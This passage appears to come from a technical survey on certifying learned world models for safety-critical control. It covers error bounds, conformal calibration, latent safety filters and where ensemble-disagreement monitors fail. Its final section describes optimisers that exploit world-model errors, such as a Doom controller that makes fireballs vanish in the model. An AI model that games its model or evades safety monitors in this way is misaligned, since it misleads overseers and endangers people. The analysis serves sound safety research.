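Errors can add up over many steps, so bounding the error at each step does not by itself keep the plant near the plan. Knuth and colleagues therefore require at least as many controls as state variables, so that at every step the controller can choose an action that would return the model exactly to the plan. The real state then stays within ε of the plan. They tested this on simulated systems, where the true dynamics are known. In 70 runs of a two-dimensional system with ε = 0.215, the largest deviation was 0.199. For a seven-joint robot arm avoiding a table, the largest deviation was 0.107 and the bound was 0.111. When they ran the plans for the two-dimensional system without feedback,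 the largest deviation averaged 12.8, even though the plans lay entirely within the valid region.

The method assumes that the samples are independent and that the next state depends only on the recorded state and action. The second assumption fails for a car that brakes on both dry asphalt and ice if the model has no variable for the road surface. The same recorded state and action then lead to different outcomes, and no finite *K* exists. If all the samples come from dry roads, this problem does not show up in the estimate of *K*, and the bound fails on ice. The statistical result is also exact only for infinitely many pairs, and a finite sample can miss a narrow region where the error changes sharply.

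Dense coverage requires many samples. For a drone with six state variables and six controls, Knuth and colleagues trained the network on nine million samples and used another million to estimate *K*. On a regular grid in twelve dimensions, halving the distance *b* takes 2¹² (4,096) times as many points.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to bound the next one, whatever their distribution. It requires *N* errors from tests not used in training and a choice of acceptable failure probability α. The bound is the *k*-th smallest of these errors, where *k* is (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The next error is at most this large with probability at least 1 − α.

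Suppose engineers compare predicted and actual stopping distances in 19 braking tests, and the three largest errors are 1.9, 2.3 and 3.1 m. For α = 10%, *k* = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the bound is the 18th smallest error, 2.3 m. If the surrogate predicts that the car will stop after 33.3 m, it stops within 35.6 m with at least 90% probability. For α = 5%, the bound is the largest error, 3.1 m. For α = 1%, *k* rounds up to 20, but there are only 19 errors, so the rule gives no bound. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 tests, and a failure probability of one in a million requires at least 999,999.

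The proof is by counting. If the next stop is like the first 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 errors are sorted, so it is among the 18 smallest with probability 18/20. The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 20 errors is equally likely. Independent draws from a fixed distribution satisfy this assumption, but successive moments of one drive do not, because each state depends on the one before.

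Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, avoid this problem by treating a whole trajectory as one data point. Their surrogate predicts the entire trajectory at once from a starting state. For each test trajectory, they scale the errors in all variables at all time steps and keep only the largest. The conformal rule then bounds this largest scaled error. A neural network verifier computes all trajectories that the surrogate can predict from the starting set, and Hashemi and colleagues enlarge the result by the bound.

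Using one number per trajectory greatly reduces the amount of data needed. In one example, a drone has 12 state variables tracked over 100 time steps, which gives 1,200 predictions per flight. An earlier method bounded each prediction separately and divided the permitted failure probability among them. It needed at least 24 million test flights for a 99.99% guarantee, while the new method needed about 10,000.

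The guarantee is an average over starting states and conditions, and over the tests that the engineers happen to draw. If one day in ten is wet, a 90% bound can hold on every dry day and fail on every wet one. With 19 tests and a nominal coverage of 90%, there is a 5% chance that the true coverage is below about 77%. With 10,000 tests, the variation between draws almost disappears, but the difference between wet and dry days remains.

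### When conditions change after calibration

Exchangeability fails when the plant in use differs from the one in the tests. Hashemi and colleagues calibrate on a simulator and allow for a real system whose trajectories follow a somewhat different distribution. One measure of the difference is the total variation distance τ, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. If a bound fails with probability α in the simulator, it fails with probability at most α + τ in the real system. Engineers can therefore subtract τ from the failure probability they are willing to accept and calibrate the bound in the simulator to the result.

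To test this, they increased the random disturbances after calibration in simulations of the drone and an unstable oscillator. The table gives the share of trajectories whose error stayed within the bound.

| System | Largest shift allowed for (τ) | Required share | With the allowance | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0.15 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Drone, stronger disturbance | 0.25 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
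| Oscillator | 0.225 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

Without the allowance, the error bound missed its target in all three cases. The oscillator's reachable set also failed, containing only 56.5% of trajectories. The drone's reachable set still contained every trajectory tested, because the verifier's over-approximation had made the set larger than necessary.

The allowance helps only if someone knows τ. Hashemi and colleagues estimated it from 300,000 trajectories of the shifted system, which they could simulate. Engineers with that many recordings of the real plant could calibrate on them directly instead. Subtracting τ from α also leaves nothing if α is less than or equal to τ, so engineers cannot establish a failure probability of one in a million unless they can show that conditions in use differ from test conditions by less than one part in a million.

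### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Training uses the data to update a prior distribution into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. Where data are scarce, many different networks fit, and their predictions spread out. The model then includes the error set as a distribution over next states.

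Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, bound the probability that a policy reaches a goal within *N* steps without first entering an unsafe state. They work backwards from the last step, where this probability is 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere. At each earlier step it is still 1 in the goal and 0 in unsafe states, and in any other state it is the average of the following step's values over the predicted next states. No formula exists for that average, so they divide the states into small cells and compute a lower bound for each cell. After *N* steps they have a lower bound on the probability of success from every cell.

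They tried this on a simulated point mass with four state variables that has to steer around obstacles. About 80% of trajectories under the learned policies succeeded, but the certified probability averaged only about 0.2. When they chose the policy to maximise the bound instead, the average rose to between 0.60 and 0.79, depending on the obstacles.

These bounds are sound for the posterior used to compute them, which is an approximation because nobody can compute the exact posterior of such a network. Wicker and colleagues compared two approximations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples that approach the true posterior as their number grows, while variational inference fits a normal distribution and tends to underestimate uncertainty. With variational inference, the model's uncertainty about the dynamics was five to ten times smaller, and the average certified probability for the learned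 policy was 0.40, compared with 0.21 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The policies succeeded about equally often, 83% and 79% of the time. Most of the gain in certified safety therefore came from greater confidence in the model of the same point mass.

Another assumption is that the model draws new weights at every step. This is common in this literature, but a real plant has the same dynamics throughout. Suppose a robot's drift per step is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the drift is constant, the standard deviation of the total drift after 100 steps is 10. If the model redraws the drift at every step, the deviations partly cancel and the standard deviation is only 1. Letting the error change at every step made the worst-case proofs of the previous section more cautious, because the opponent chose the error. When the error is random, letting it change at every step can make the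 result too optimistic.

### Average error and the states a policy visits

Training usually minimises the average squared error, and most reports of model quality also give an average. A model with a small average error can still have very large errors where they matter. Suppose a surrogate is off by 0.002 m/s² on average over recordings of ordinary driving, and one record in a thousand comes from an emergency stop. If all the error falls on those records, the surrogate is off by 2 m/s² at every emergency stop, so it could predict a braking rate of 6 m/s² when the true rate is 4 m/s².

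The general rule follows from the definition of an average. Let *p* be the distribution of states and actions in the training data and *q* the distribution that the new policy produces. If *q* is nowhere more than *C* times as large as *p*, then

average error under *q* ≤ *C* · average error under *p*.

In the example, a policy that makes only emergency stops has *C* = 1,000. If the policy enters states that the data do not cover at all, no finite *C* exists, and the training error gives no bound.

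Knuth and colleagues measured the effect by comparing their planner with one that ignored the valid region. They tested the second planner with the same learned model and with one trained on all the available data, and counted the smaller error. In the two-dimensional system, its largest deviation from the plan still averaged 8.7, against 0.1 for the planner that stayed inside the region. For the drone, feedback raised the second planner's average from 4.3 to 10.6, because the controller computed its corrections from a model that was badly wrong outside the region. The planner entered such places because its search had no constraint against them, not because it was designed to look for them.

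Hashemi and colleagues train the surrogate to keep a high quantile of the error small, because they found that minimising the average squared error can leave a few very large errors, which determine the conformal bound. This tightens the bound for the distribution the data came from, but doesn't extend it to other states.

Collecting the missing data is often impractical. Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, points out that the most informative states in power grids, cooling systems and chemical plants are faults and near-violations of limits, which a careful operator will not cause just to record data. Data collection in Wicker and colleagues' experiments similarly steered away from obstacles. In parts of the unsafe regions that it had barely explored, even the policy with the best certificate chose actions that did not lead out of those regions.

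### The error that matters depends on the controller

A related difficulty is that a model can be good enough for one controller and useless for another, so engineers cannot judge it without knowing which controller will use it. Control theorists, including Robert Skelton and Michel Gevers, have studied this problem since the late 1980s under the name identification for control.

For example, suppose the model is *x*′ = 0.99*x* + 0.01*u*, but in the real plant every action takes effect one step late. An engineer tests the model by setting *u* = 1 and watching *x* climb from 0 towards 1. The model and the plant never differ by more than 0.01 during the test, so the model looks accurate. With the gentle controller *u* = −10*x*, the model and the plant return to zero at nearly the same rate. With the aggressive controller *u* = −120*x*, the model predicts that each step shrinks a deviation to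 about a fifth of its size, but the real plant oscillates with swings that grow by almost 10% per step.

The one-step error in this plant is a hundredth of the change in the action from one step to the next. During the test the action changed once, by 1, so the test data would fully support an error set of ±0.01. The aggressive controller, switched on at *x* = 1, changes the action by 120 in one step and produces an error of 1.2, which is 120 times larger than that set allows.

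A model can also predict poorly without control but well under feedback. Take a plant *x*′ = *x* + *u* and a model *x*′ = 0.9*x* + *u*, both starting at 1. With no action, the plant stays at 1 while the model falls below 0.01 within 50 steps. With *u* = −0.8*x*, the two never differ by more than 0.1, because the controller removes most of any deviation before the model's error can build up. Modelling this plant's slow behaviour more accurately improves the fit but hardly changes the closed loop.

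Feedback can distort the data as well. Ghosh warns that a model trained only on observations of a plant under one controller learns that controller's behaviour together with the physics, and will generally mispredict the effects of other actions. For example, if operators of a data centre turn up the cooling whenever the servers run hot, their records will show strong cooling alongside high temperatures. A model fitted to those records without the server load could predict that more cooling makes the room warmer. Ghosh also recalls an early case from fluid dynamics, in which researchers described turbulent flow by a few recurring patterns extracted from data, and using this description to control the flow changed the patterns.

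All of the estimation methods above have this dependence. Hashemi and colleagues' drone flies under a fixed neural controller, and the surrogate predicts the combined behaviour of drone and controller. If engineers retrain the controller, the old test flights are no longer exchangeable with new ones, so the engineers must repeat the tests. Knuth and colleagues' valid region is less affected because it consists of state-action pairs, so an untested action proposed by a planner falls outside it. In the delay example, though, the error depends on the previous action, which the model does not record.

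The usual remedy in identification for control is to repeatedly fit a model, design a controller, run it cautiously on the plant, and refit the model to the new data. Researchers often develop learned policies the same way. Gupta and Hwang add the trajectories of each new policy to the training set until performance stops improving, and Wicker and colleagues collect data in a similar loop. After each round, the data describe the states that the previous policy visited. The remaining gap is small if the last update changed the policy only a little, but neither work derives a numerical bound from this. Xiaoma Wang and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that when a planner queries a model during operation, its search determines which parts of the learned dynamics matter most. Changing the planner can therefore expose errors that were harmless before.

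### Certificates that learned models lack

Engineers had compact predictive models of complicated plants long before neural world models, and some came with error bounds. Ghosh compares the two traditions. A reduced-order model replaces a slow simulation, for example of the air in a room, with a few numbers, each measuring how strongly a typical pattern is present. Predicting those numbers is fast enough for control. In one system from the early 2010s, about a hundred sensors measured the temperatures in a data centre, and a reduced-order model predicted how those temperatures would respond to the cooling units. An analytical error bound determined when the controller could rely on the prediction.

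A linear example shows how such bounds can be obtained. Suppose the true temperatures *x* solve the equation *Ax* = *b*, and a fast model predicts *y* instead. Substituting *y* into the equation leaves a residual *r* = *b* − *Ay*, which equals *A*(*x* − *y*). The error |*x* − *y*| is therefore at most |*r*|/*s*, where *s* is the smallest factor by which *A* stretches any vector. Engineers can compute this bound without computing the true solution. They can do the same for a neural network's prediction, but only if they have the equation, and they often train a network because the equation is unknown.

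Ghosh ranks an analytical bound that holds before the model makes its prediction as the strongest certificate. Checks against the governing equations, conformal bounds with guaranteed coverage, and certified monitors that can override a learned policy are weaker but still useful. Uncalibrated confidence does not count as a certificate. Engineers often train several networks and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Ghosh calls this "a diagnostic, not a certificate", because all the networks can agree and be wrong. By that standard, the spread of a Bayesian network's predictions is also a diagnostic until someone has checked it against the plant.

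He proposes an acceptance test for models that control critical systems. For every action it proposes, the model must either predict the consequence within a certified tolerance or report that it cannot. Average accuracy does not affect the result, so a model that cannot detect its limits fails even if it is more accurate than one that passes. The planner of Knuth and colleagues nearly passes because it rejects every action outside the valid region, but its tolerance holds only with 93% probability and under the assumptions about sampling and determinism.

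The comparison makes the older tradition look slightly better than it is. Ghosh, an independent researcher who wants to combine the two, lists its weaknesses: the patterns combine only linearly, the bounds cover only seconds into the future, and those bounds contain constants that engineers calibrated from measurements in one building and could not reuse in the next.

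## World models that predict too little harm

The error bounds in the previous section mostly limit how far a prediction can be from the truth in any direction, but a safety proof only needs to rule out errors that make the system look safer than it is. Let *V*(*s*) be the smallest margin the real closed loop keeps from the unsafe set when it starts in state *s*, which is negative if it enters that set. Let *V̂*(*s*) be the margin the model predicts. The verifier certifies *s* if *V̂*(*s*) is positive. If *V̂*(*s*) never exceeds *V*(*s*), every certificate is true, even when *V̂*(*s*) is far below *V*(*s*).

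For the braking car, a conservative model can at worst make the verifier reject a safe controller. An optimistic model can yield a valid proof that the car will stop in time even though the real car hits the wall.

Errors that make a world model predict too little harm are also harder to notice than errors that make it predict too much. When a proof fails, engineers look for the cause, as Julian and Kochenderfer did with their aircraft. But a false certificate looks exactly like a true one, so engineers who get one have little reason to keep checking the model.

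In reinforcement learning, "optimism under uncertainty" is a deliberate exploration strategy. An agent that doesn't know what an action does assumes the best plausible outcome, so it tries the action and corrects its model if the outcome is worse. This works where mistakes are tolerable. An optimistic world model, in the sense used here, predicts too little harm because of an unintended error. Since a safety proof is supposed to make the risky trial unnecessary, the trial that would correct the error may never take place.

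### How a learned model becomes optimistic

A network that minimises squared error learns to predict the average outcome for each state and action, which makes it optimistic when failures are the minority, as they usually are. Suppose engineers record 100 stops, 90 on dry roads at 6 m/s² and 10 on wet roads at 4.5 m/s², but don't record the road surface. The network learns a braking rate of 5.85 m/s² and predicts that the car stops after 34.2 m. That is slightly pessimistic for dry roads, but the car needs 44.4 m on a wet road, so the model fails to predict the crashes there. If 90 of the stops had been on wet roads, the same averaging would have given a predicted distance of 43 m and no false proof.

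Failures are a minority of the training data because people avoid them. Robots often learn from demonstrations in which a person completes the task, so the data contain little evidence of what happens when an action goes wrong. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical result in models that predict video of a robot arm. The gripper misses an object, but the model generates a video in which the object rises with the gripper anyway.

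A model can also leave out a danger because its task doesn't require representing it. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* points out that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a fact needed to act safely. For example, a model trained to predict how well a robot stacks boxes may not learn to represent whether someone's hand is between the boxes.

### Safety filters trained inside the model

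These errors become more serious when engineers also use the model to learn what counts as dangerous. Latent safety filters do this. They extend the kind of reachability analysis that Gupta and Hwang used to robots that rely on cameras. Camera images contain far too many numbers for the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, so a network compresses what the robot has observed into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state *z*. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A classifier *l*(*z*), trained on labelled recordings, is negative for failures such as a toppled tower. The filter then learns

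*V*(*z*) = min{*l*(*z*), max *V*(*z*′)},

where *z*′ is the predicted next state and the maximum runs over all actions. *V* is the worst margin along the best path still available, so a negative value means that no action can prevent a failure. When the robot's usual policy proposes an action, the filter predicts the next state and looks up *V* there. If *V* is above a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a safety policy, trained to keep *V* as high as possible, takes over.

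Unlike Gupta and Hwang's equation, this one has no opponent that adds the most harmful model error. The filter also learns *V* entirely from trajectories that the world model generates, so if the model wrongly predicts that an action ends well, *V* rates the action as safe.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show this with a Dubins car, a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car has to avoid two regions, one of which it never enters in the training data. When the researchers had the model predict a drive into that region, the next predicted image showed the car in a safe place elsewhere. Training a filter on such predictions would not teach it to stop the car.

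Their remedy, UNISafe, measures disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained networks, whose predictions should differ most where data are scarce. It treats any transition with too much disagreement as a failure, in addition to the failures that the classifier recognises. The researchers set the disagreement threshold by conformal prediction on recordings held out of training.

In a test where none of the 1,000 training trajectories entered the unsafe region, UNISafe correctly identified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. A simpler check, based only on how closely the predicted latent state resembled the training data, identified 56% of the unsafe states. The world model had replaced unfamiliar situations with familiar ones, so its predictions looked normal. UNISafe's result also depended heavily on its threshold, and the share of unsafe states it identified fell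 from 95% to 43% when Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3.

They then tried the filters on a simulated robot arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the stack. The table gives the results from 1,000 starting positions. LatentSafe is an earlier filter without the ensemble. The last row uses a cruder measure of disagreement, which also reacts to ordinary randomness.

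| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, cruder measure | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The ensemble failed a third less often than LatentSafe, but it still failed in one attempt in five. The last row shows that more caution reduced failures by two percentage points and successes by 18.

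In an experiment with a real robot arm, the researchers trained the model on 720 recordings of Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without making it collapse. When they replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had brought the tower down, it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with LatentSafe.

The researchers had no examples of unknown dangers, so they calibrated UNISafe's threshold only on familiar data. The resulting conformal guarantee limits how often UNISafe raises a false alarm about a familiar transition, but not how often a dangerous unfamiliar transition stays below the threshold, which is the error that matters for safety. Seo and colleagues don't claim that the filter prevents every failure, and they add that a model can be wrong even where it has plenty of data.

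### When the whole ensemble is wrong

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a Dubins car under normal conditions. They then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times faster than in training, and placed an obstacle beyond the point where the car enters the zone. The filters LatentSafe, UNISafe and ACoFi all let the car hit the obstacle.

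UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the collision. Cao and Bansal also mapped the score over positions and headings, and found no noticeable difference between inside and outside the slippery zone. The score depends only on the current latent state and the action. In the zone, the car's position, heading and steering all resemble situations from training, and every network in the ensemble has learned the same speed from the same recordings, so their predictions agree and the score stays low. Networks trained on dry roads would likewise predict similar braking distances on a wet road.

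ACoFi adjusts its threshold during operation. It estimates how safe an action is, then compares this with a second estimate computed from the state that follows. If the second is lower, the filter becomes more cautious. For several steps after the car entered the zone, the second estimate was no lower, so the threshold did not change. ACoFi had learned to estimate safety inside the faulty world model. Cao and Bansal conclude that the comparison measures whether the two estimates are consistent with each other, and that consistent estimates can both be wrong.

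At each step, their own filter measures the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new camera image. It uses recent distances to set the radius of a ball around the next prediction. It then searches the ball for the latent state with the lowest *V* and bases its decision on that value. When the car entered the slippery zone, the distance rose sharply, the ball grew, and the safety policy steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

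In the experiments with robot arms, Cao and Bansal adjusted the size of the ball at each step, aiming for the observed state to fall outside it in 20% of steps. Each such miss lowers the permitted miss rate for the next step by 4 percentage points, and each hit raises it by 1 point. The ball therefore tends to grow when misses occur more than once in five steps, and to shrink when they are less frequent. An upper limit on its size, calibrated on earlier runs, stops the search from reaching latent states that may not correspond to anything physical.

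An ensemble's warning can also fade during a long prediction. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Biased Dreams*, using the same recurrent type of world model as Cao and Bansal. They trained the model on four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, and let it predict 50 steps ahead without new images. They measured the true error by executing the same actions in the simulator. From unfamiliar starting states, the disagreement in an ensemble of five networks was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, even as the predicted body positions moved further from those in the simulator.

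Berger and colleagues think that the model pulls its predictions towards situations that are common in the training data, where the networks agree. They regard this as an observation that still needs a formal explanation. By contrast, when an ensemble that worked directly with joint positions and speeds began from an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable, and the disagreement among its networks rose with the error and would have served as a warning.

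Without new images, the model also systematically predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator. A likely reason is that the trained policy had produced much of the data, so the figure was running well in the common situations. Drifting towards those situations would therefore raise the predicted reward. The experiment measured reward, not safety, but Seo and colleagues' model made the same kind of error when it showed the car jumping out of the unsafe region.

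### Cao and Bansal's robot arms

The slippery car example isolates one cause of failure. For a harder test, Cao and Bansal simulated an arm that has to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Failures were not rare in the training data, which contained 1,714 safe trajectories and 1,286 failed ones, but the model still misjudged where the danger began. In one run, LatentSafe intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover.

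Under normal conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a comparable success rate. They then disturbed the model by changing the length of its time steps or feeding it delayed images. Their filter had the highest success rate under these disturbances and was much safer than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often classified the arm's situation as unfamiliar and stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished than it had under normal conditions. They consider this acceptable because a robot can continue after a pause but can't undo knocking over a vase.

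In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. A throw failed if the tomato landed outside. Cao and Bansal trained the model on 350 successful and 150 failed throws. They then replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes in each of three conditions with each of the four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

| Condition | Failed throws that the filters rescued |
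|---|---|
| Same kind of throw as in training | All four filters rescued a significant number |
| Tomato suddenly jerked out of the dustpan | Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe rescued many, LatentSafe and ACoFi few |
| Images ten steps old | Cao and Bansal's filter rescued a significant number, the best of the others 50% fewer |

At 15 steps per second, an image ten steps old is two thirds of a second out of date. Cao and Bansal suspect that such images lead to wrong predictions that still look normal, so the ensemble doesn't react. In one run they examined closely, UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold although the prediction error was high throughout.

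Each condition had only 20 failed throws to rescue, so "50% fewer" means a difference of at most ten throws. The replays also followed a fixed sequence of actions, so UNISafe avoided the stalling that hurt its performance in simulation. The experiment does show that a filter's disagreement score can be low while its model is badly wrong, on a real robot as well as in simulation.

Cao and Bansal say that their method is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee. Their theorem is about the size of the ball. By this theorem, with the hardware settings and a run of 150 steps (ten seconds), there is at least a 75% probability that the real error exceeds the ball's radius in at most 56% of steps. One step with an error that large could be enough to lose the tomato. The theorem also assumes that new trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. The filter can break this assumption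 because its recovery actions lead to movements that the calibration set may not contain.

### Finding the gaps in the data

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, are more hopeful. They use "hallucination" to mean predictions that look plausible but differ from what would really happen. In one example, a model redraws an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data, then predicts movement through the wrong maze. They argue that such errors come mainly from gaps in the data, which developers can find and fill.

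Researchers trained a model with 350 million parameters on video of 200 simulated tasks and computed three warning signals. The first measures how much a predicted frame changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes it again. The second measures how unsteady the prediction is while the model generates it, and the third measures how much the prediction varies between random seeds. On about 9,000 short sequences held out of training, each signal's correlation with prediction accuracy had a magnitude of about 0.8.

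Hansen and Wang then used the first signal to collect data on ten tasks that the model had never seen. Their agent looked for trajectories with a high signal and carried them out, so it sought the situations that UNISafe would avoid. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average score was 0.28 without new data, compared with 0.12 for random actions. The score was 0.33 after 50 new trajectories per task, and 0.36 with data from experts or human players.

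This is consistent with the slippery car result. Hansen and Wang's test sequences came from the same tasks, with the same physics, as the training data. Their signals find places where the model had too little training data. In the slippery zone, the training data included many similar positions and headings, but the physics had changed. Berger and colleagues' result is also compatible, since they found that disagreement is informative about a single step but stops being useful over a long prediction.

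The remedy applies in fewer cases than the warning. In a simulator, 50 trajectories through the model's worst regions are very easy to collect. With a Jenga robot, each one may collapse the tower, and nobody can collect them for a harm that must never happen. Hansen and Wang also leave open whether their findings hold for much larger models and for real robots.

### Testing robot policies in generated video

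Developers have begun to test robot policies inside video world models because real trials are slow and expensive. The policy chooses actions based on generated images, the world model generates the next images, and a person or another AI model judges whether the robot succeeded. Comparing these success rates with those from real trials directly measures whether the world model overestimates success, and by how much.

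Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their model underestimated success in one test and overestimated it in another. They first tested a policy that had produced some of the model's training data. The model predicted too little success on four groups of tasks, for example 69% when the true rate was 91%. They then added random noise to the policy's actions, which made it behave in unfamiliar ways and mostly fail. The model predicted success rates of 50%, 28% and 12% at three levels of noise, when the true rates were 9%, 6% and 0%. The standard errors are large, up to 16 percentage points, and the true rates in this test came from a conventional simulator. The AI judge probably didn't cause the overestimates, because it rarely mistook a failure for a success in videos with known outcomes.

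The change of sign matters when a developer tries to correct the bias. A developer who calibrated the model on familiar policies would conclude that it is too pessimistic and raise its estimates, which would make the estimates for unfamiliar policies even worse.

Later models show a smaller bias of the same kind. Wang, Yan and colleagues compared generated and real success rates for three policies on four tasks with a physical robot. *DreamTrue* (2026) makes a similar comparison for four policies, with a simulator as the reference. Both studies fitted a straight line to their results, with and without their own remedies. The table shows what those lines predict.

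| Model | True success 10% | True success 50% | True success 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProWorld without failure data | 26% | 56% | 87% |
| ProWorld with failure data | 19% | 52% | 84% |
| DreamTrue's baseline | 18% | 55% | 91% |
| DreamTrue | 9% | 51% | 92% |

Without correction, the models predict the success rates of good policies fairly accurately but greatly overestimate those of bad ones. In DreamTrue's baseline, this was mostly because the model predicted that failed grasps would succeed. ProWorld added 71 hours of simulated recordings with many failures to a training set of about 6,500 hours, which roughly halved the overestimate for a policy that succeeds 10% of the time. DreamTrue almost eliminated the bias on average, but its typical error for a single policy and task was still 7 percentage points.

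Most researchers in this area report the correlation between predicted and real success rates, which can hide overestimates of success. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), for example, uses it as its central measure. A model that adds 20 percentage points to every policy's success rate would still have a correlation of 1. In ProWorld, the failure data raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95 but cut the overestimate at the low end by almost half.

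The best correlations are very high. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies in 540 evaluations, with a model that also learned from failures, and *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88 for a model trained on a robot's undirected play. Such models are useful for choosing between policies, and the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) recommends them for that purpose, though it notes that predicted and real success rates don't always match. But a safety case usually needs an absolute number, such as a failure rate below 1%, which a correct ranking doesn't provide. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that even the ranking may be wrong when a simulator tuned on familiar policies evaluates one that visits new states.

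### What a verifier could notice

If a guaranteed-safe AI system's world model leaves out a harm, how it is left out determines whether the verifier can detect the gap.

If the specification mentions something that the model doesn't represent, the omission is obvious. For example, a verifier can't check a limit on a toxic gas if the model has no variable for the gas, so the engineers have to extend the model before they can attempt the proof.

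A world model may represent a dangerous gas but contain no event that releases it. Every controller then passes verification. Engineers can detect this kind of gap by running the verifier on a deliberately reckless controller. For example, if a controller that accelerates a car towards a wall is also certified, the model contains no crashes, and the certificate for a careful controller doesn't show that it avoids them.

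A verifier can correctly reject one unsafe system and still certify another if the model includes the harm but omits or understates one way it can happen. For example, with a model that covers only dry roads, a verifier could reject a reckless car but wrongly certify a careful one that is unsafe on wet roads. No computation within the model can distinguish this certificate from a sound one, and a better verifier would only prove the same false claim with tighter bounds. The verifier also can't detect a harm missing from both the model and the specification, because it checks only the specified properties.

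If a model also outputs its uncertainty, the verifier could treat uncertain predictions as unsafe, as UNISafe does. This would catch some unfamiliar situations, but it would not have caught the slippery zone, where the models in the ensemble made similar predictions.

Cao and Bansal's filter did catch it, for two reasons that may not hold for a harm the model leaves out. First, the model already contained the obstacle and was wrong only about the speed, so the search for a worse state nearby could find one. If the model had contained no obstacle, *V* could have been high everywhere in the ball, and a larger ball would not have helped. Second, the filter received new images while the car was already in the zone and still had time to turn. A verifier that checks a plan before anyone carries it out has no such images, and if the plan's first step does the damage, new images would arrive too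 late to prevent it.

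## Policies that exploit errors in the world model

Any policy that drove into Cao and Bansal's slippery zone would have behaved differently from the model's prediction. Such errors do more damage when an optimiser, a program that searches for a policy, runs inside the model. It compares many candidates and keeps those with the highest predicted scores. Some score well because they are good and others only because the model is wrong about them, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Model exploitation means that a policy scores well in the model because of the model's errors and then does badly in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces this use of "exploit" back to the 1990s, but the phrase became common only after Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018).

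### Fireballs that never come

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room in the video game Doom. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). They recorded 10,000 games played with random moves and trained a world model on them. One network compressed each image to 64 numbers, and another predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then used this model to evolve a controller with 1,088 parameters, repeatedly varying the parameters and favouring the variants that survived longest in the model.

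In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing a single shot in some of the games predicted by the model. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. These movements don't work in Doom itself, and Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually visits states unlike those in the training data, where the model is wrong. Their controller could also read the model's hidden state, the memory from which the model computes its predictions, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

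The model's "temperature" was raised to make its predictions more random and therefore harder to exploit. The table shows average scores for controllers trained at different temperatures. For comparison, a policy that moved at random survived 210 steps in the real game.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
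| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers nearly reached the limit in the model but did slightly worse than random in the game. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the controller did better in the game than predicted.

Exploitation does not explain all of the gap at low temperatures. At 0.10 the model's monsters never shoot, whatever the player does, so every policy gets a nearly perfect score without having to exploit an error. The model omits the shooting, just as the model in the previous section omitted any event that would release the gas. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation because they vanish only when the player moves in particular ways. Finding the best temperature also required tests in the real game, which were possible only because dying in Doom is harmless.

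### Why a rare error is enough

A model can be right about almost every plan and still be wrong about the one an optimiser picks. Suppose a planner generates a million candidate plans, of which 10,000 are harmful. The model approves every safe plan and one in a thousand of the harmful ones, so ten of the 990,010 approved plans are harmful. An approved plan chosen at random has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. But if the harmful plans score higher than the safe ones, perhaps because they save time by skipping a precaution, an optimiser that takes the best-scoring approved plan will choose one of the ten.

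Tests on random plans would probably not reveal this. If engineers tested 10,000 approved plans chosen at random, they would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten. A more accurate model helps, but a larger search can cancel the improvement. If the model misses only one in a million harmful plans, it will probably miss none among a million candidates, but among a billion it will again miss about ten.

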